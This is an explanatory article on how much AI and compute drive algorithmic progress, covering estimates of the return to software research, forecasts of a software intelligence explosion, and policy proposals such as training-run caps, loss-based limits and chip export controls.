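Barlark reports a calculation by Tadepalli in which AI reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. This agrees with the last row if his 80% is a share of only the explained four-fifths, since 80% of 80 is 64. He also thinks it implausible that a leading company would be slow to move compute to where it is most useful. For such slowness to justify an 80% share for AI, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

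METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had no reason for this particular expansion of experiment compute, so it is fair to credit AI with the gains from the expansion as well as those from its direct assistance. Tadepalli considers it possible that METR counted this way. For a government thinking of limiting experiment compute, the useful question is how fast progress would have been with AI but without the expansion. If the overall rate doubled, his shares at a constant price imply that progress in that case would have been 2^0.64, or about 1.6, times as fast as without AI.

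Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to extra precautions if progress becomes twice as fast as before and the speedup is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its filing for a share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has. Anthropic has an incentive to credit AI, because AI that speeds up research impresses investors, but crediting compute could postpone the precautions.

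### Sutskever's case that ideas are scarce

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that major AI advances had not required huge amounts of compute, which is almost the opposite of what most AI executives say. Sutskever worked on AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. He said that AlexNet used two GPUs, and that no experiment for the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, equivalent to perhaps two today. He added that even OpenAI's first reasoning model did not need an extraordinary amount of compute.

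Sutskever accepts that compute was once the limit. In the 1990s, researchers with good ideas could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks today's computers are large enough to show whether an idea works, though he accepts that building the best system takes more compute, particularly when everybody follows the same approach. He also thinks the success of scaling since about 2020 led companies to copy one another until there were more companies than ideas.

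The examples are accurate, but they include only breakthroughs that researchers could make with the machines of their day, so an idea that needed 10,000 GPUs to show any benefit could not have been on the list. The GPU counts also leave out the compute used to search for these breakthroughs, which at Google included a huge comparison of recurrent translation models shortly before the transformer.

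Sutskever added that large companies spend much of their compute on serving users, so a small company is closer to them in research budget than in total spending. OpenAI's 2024 figures support this point only slightly. Serving users took about a quarter of its compute spending, and R&D compute outside final training runs came to $4.5 billion in that year alone. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion in all. The company also has an obvious interest in persuading investors that good judgement can make up for fewer chips.

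Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an idea. A researcher at Anthropic who tries ten changes to a training recipe has plenty of ideas in one sense, but may have none that would replace the transformer. More compute for experiments would let a company test its backlog of modest improvements faster, but it would help with new directions only if somebody had thought of one to test.

### Surveys and researchers with few chips

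Researchers outside the large companies did not always put compute first. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and reported in 2023 that they were more likely to see a shortage of talented people than a shortage of compute as their main constraint. The survey came before most of the recent growth in spending, and it covered many kinds of AI research that don't need large models.

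A smaller survey from 2024, led by Apoorv Khandelwal at Brown University, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 out of 5 or lower. His team also found that, with better settings, it could reproduce the training of a language model with 1 billion parameters using about a third of the original GPU time. Academics could therefore relieve some of their shortage of compute through better engineering.

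The NanoGPT speedrun contest shows how much work improvements take when compute is cheap. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. AI agents that could spend up to $10,000 per attempt did little better, with the two best models achieving improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

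At $2 per GPU-hour, one run of the contest's record program on eight H100s costs about 40 cents. The labour behind a 1% improvement costs more than 6,000 times as much, so contributors are limited mainly by good ideas and the time to develop them. A test at 10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,400, and one at 10^23 FLOP about $140,000. If each failed idea cost that much, contributors would soon be limited by compute instead.

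## Forecasts: algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing

If much of the progress in algorithms came from running known methods at larger scale, progress should slow when compute stops growing. The size of the slowdown matters in two debates. One is about some proposals to restrain AI by capping the compute of any single training run. Such a cap gets weaker each year as developers learn to do more with the same compute. The other is about the "software intelligence explosion" that some people expect, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software so fast that capabilities shoot up without any new chips.

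### The return to software research

Forecasts of such an explosion depend heavily on r, the return to software research. In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines r so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

An explosion requires an r above 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as many researchers are working on it. It therefore takes

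2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is above 1, this number is below 1 and the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they come more and more slowly. Here is how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years |
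| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 86 years |

This simple model ignores the possibility that experiment compute holds the researchers back.

Forecasters commonly estimate r from past progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the formula:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They are based on efficiency improving 3-fold a year, whereas his own best guess is 10-fold. If growth rates are measured as logarithms, replacing 3-fold with 10-fold would by itself roughly double r.

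### How growing compute inflates r

Compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion. It grew enormously over the years used to estimate algorithmic progress, which made scale-dependent algorithms more valuable. In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture of experts gives a 1.1x gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4x gain at 10^25. A forecaster who credits the invention with the full 4x will overestimate what the same research would have achieved on fixed hardware.

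Davidson shows how a company could correct for this, again with invented numbers. In 2025 it trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.

To correct the figure, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the smaller model, so the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

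Suppose the company's research inputs grew 2.7-fold that year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1. The uncorrected r is then ln(3.3), or 1.2, and the corrected r is ln(2.5), or 0.9. In this example, the correction turns an explosion into a slowdown. The numbers assume fairly strong scale dependence, with a gain that grows 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, one group measured 1.26 for mixtures of experts, and the transformer's figure against the LSTM is 2.4.

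Davidson nevertheless expects the real correction to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between measurements. If the company in the example measured every three months, and its improvements arrived evenly through the year, compute would grow only 1.3-fold between measurements. The correction would lower r by about 7%, from 1.2 to 1.1.

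This reasoning applies to figures that companies mostly don't publish. The published estimates of r probably need a larger correction, because they use the 3-fold yearly rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers more than a decade of models and can count the growing value of old inventions as new progress. Frequent measurement also does not show whether the company would have found the 2026 methods at all if its compute had not been growing.

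### Data that could settle the question

Davidson wants companies to publish the results of this calculation. The calculation requires a scaling curve for each year's methods and a test of the new methods at the old level of compute. A company that tests ideas at a series of sizes probably already has most of this data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

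In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A plot of loss against date can't separate the effect of the research from that of the compute.

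Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further without much larger training runs.

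This is evidence against the view that algorithms improve only when training runs grow. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if all compute stopped growing, because the limit of 10^26 FLOP applies to single models and Anthropic could still expand its experiments. An upper limit also doesn't show how much training compute changed between successive models.

### Forecasts of a larger slowdown

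Ho puts more weight on training compute than Davidson does. He points out that existing models of an intelligence explosion make progress depend on research effort, sometimes together with experiment compute. To his knowledge, none includes larger training runs as a source of software progress, so they may overstate researchers' contribution. This made him think an explosion is less likely than he previously thought, though still possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year at about 15%.

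In principle, AI researchers could escape the bottleneck by finding new methods that work very well at today's scale, or many scale-invariant methods that bring big gains in capability. Ho suspects that both are hard, since otherwise people would have found them already. He takes more seriously the possibility that better data, such as better tasks for reinforcement learning, could drive an explosion. He notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and thinks data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do.

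Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy or chip shortages or new regulation, would keep developers from getting the full benefit of known algorithms and make new ones harder to recognize. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a member of Sanderson's team, similarly concludes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That claim is stronger than the transformer's history supports, since its inventors needed only eight GPUs for the final runs.

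Other sceptics rely on diminishing returns. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, even a perfect correction for compute would leave r too low.

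### The doubling time at fixed compute

Forethought estimated the slowdown from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

Progress at fixed compute would therefore be about half as fast, and r would also halve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) says this could very plausibly block an explosion. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and ten doublings would take 86 years instead of three.

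The current version of the paper gives lower rates but a similar pattern. Its total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 is a doubling every 11 months. At 10^18 FLOP, the fitted curves and the paper's allowance for other improvements imply a gain of about 160-fold, or a doubling every 18 months. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they credit to better hardware over a decade.

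These figures show how much past inventions helped at a very small scale, so they don't directly forecast what would happen if compute stopped growing today. If researchers in 2012 had already had 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each run and had made the same inventions, they would have achieved the full 3,360-fold gain without any growth in compute. A freeze today would leave companies with at least that much compute per run, but they already use transformers. Their progress would depend on how much new inventions add at the current scale.

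As a rough guide, the same reconstruction gives about a 9.6-fold gain at 2023 budgets from changes other than the transformer. Spread over the six years from 2017, that is a doubling every 22 months. Capabilities would probably improve faster, because this figure leaves out reinforcement learning and better data.

### Improvements that need larger computers to find

Scale-dependent algorithms can also make future progress faster than past progress suggests. Forethought describes a world in which each level of compute makes a new set of improvements available, which researchers gradually find. The set may be larger at scales nobody has reached yet. If compute rose from about 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP per run before AI took over the research, the AI systems might find many algorithms that nobody could have found at today's scale.

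Larger runs can also make a good idea easier to notice. A gain of 1.1 is easy to mistake for the effect of better tuning, but if it grows to 5 at a larger scale, even a careless test will reveal it. Forethought suggests that extra compute can therefore partly substitute for research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

Progress after a compute freeze would depend on how much of the current pool remains unexplored. If researchers have barely begun to explore it, progress could continue for years on the same machines. Forethought offers only loose analogies for the size of future pools, such as the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate's can. Such analogies are a good reason to distrust extrapolation from the past, but they don't provide a faster rate to use instead.

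### Caps on training runs

One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, so it also recommends restricting research on algorithms. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If progress at fixed compute were half as fast, a factor of about 1.7 each year, the run would match one that takes only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today.

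Forethought concludes that a compute cap could last longer than its supporters assume, and that the case for restricting research is weaker. But the slower rate of algorithmic progress comes from pretraining, and a developer under a cap could still improve its data or copy the outputs of stronger models. Reinforcement learning counts towards a cap only if regulators include it.

Anthropic's disclosure made some people more pessimistic about caps. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful capabilities require. Both views are reasonable, and Anthropic has not published enough to decide between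 them.

McCandlish concludes more narrowly that relying only on the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's frontier AI law would miss some capable models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, along with considering what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to bring in more of its own models than theirs.

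OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would not weaken as pretraining algorithms improved, because it would apply to a model's loss regardless of how much compute was used to reach it.

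Kaplan objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to his data, as summarized in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and external auditors working inside the companies.

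### Slowing algorithms while compute grows

In a scenario called AI 2040, governments slow progress in algorithms instead of capping compute, and training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought doubts this would work if the important improvements depend on scale. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, it argues, even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times, so somebody would probably notice.

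Keeping one method secret would be harder in such a world, and larger machines would keep making other methods worth finding. The argument is weaker for algorithms that work only after a long series of correct choices. The first transformer prototypes, for example, did no better than LSTMs. But each tenfold increase in compute would widen a working version's advantage and give more people a reason to look for it.

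### Unequal gains and export controls

A scale-dependent idea also helps the largest developers most. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, ten times as much compute lowers the loss above the floor by 14% for an LSTM and by 19% for a transformer. So when everyone switched to transformers, a developer with ten times its rival's compute increased its lead, even though both used the same published design.

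Export controls on chips may work partly by slowing algorithmic progress. A country with fewer chips trains smaller models, gains less from each idea that depends on scale, and has more trouble discovering such ideas. It can still avoid much of the work of discovery by copying methods that larger developers have already tested and published.

Sanderson and colleagues stress that methods that work at any scale will keep improving models under hardware limits. Restrictions on chips therefore slow a developer's progress without stopping it. But in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, such methods gave less than a tenfold gain in total. A developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute could not close the gap with these methods alone, and the rival could use them too.
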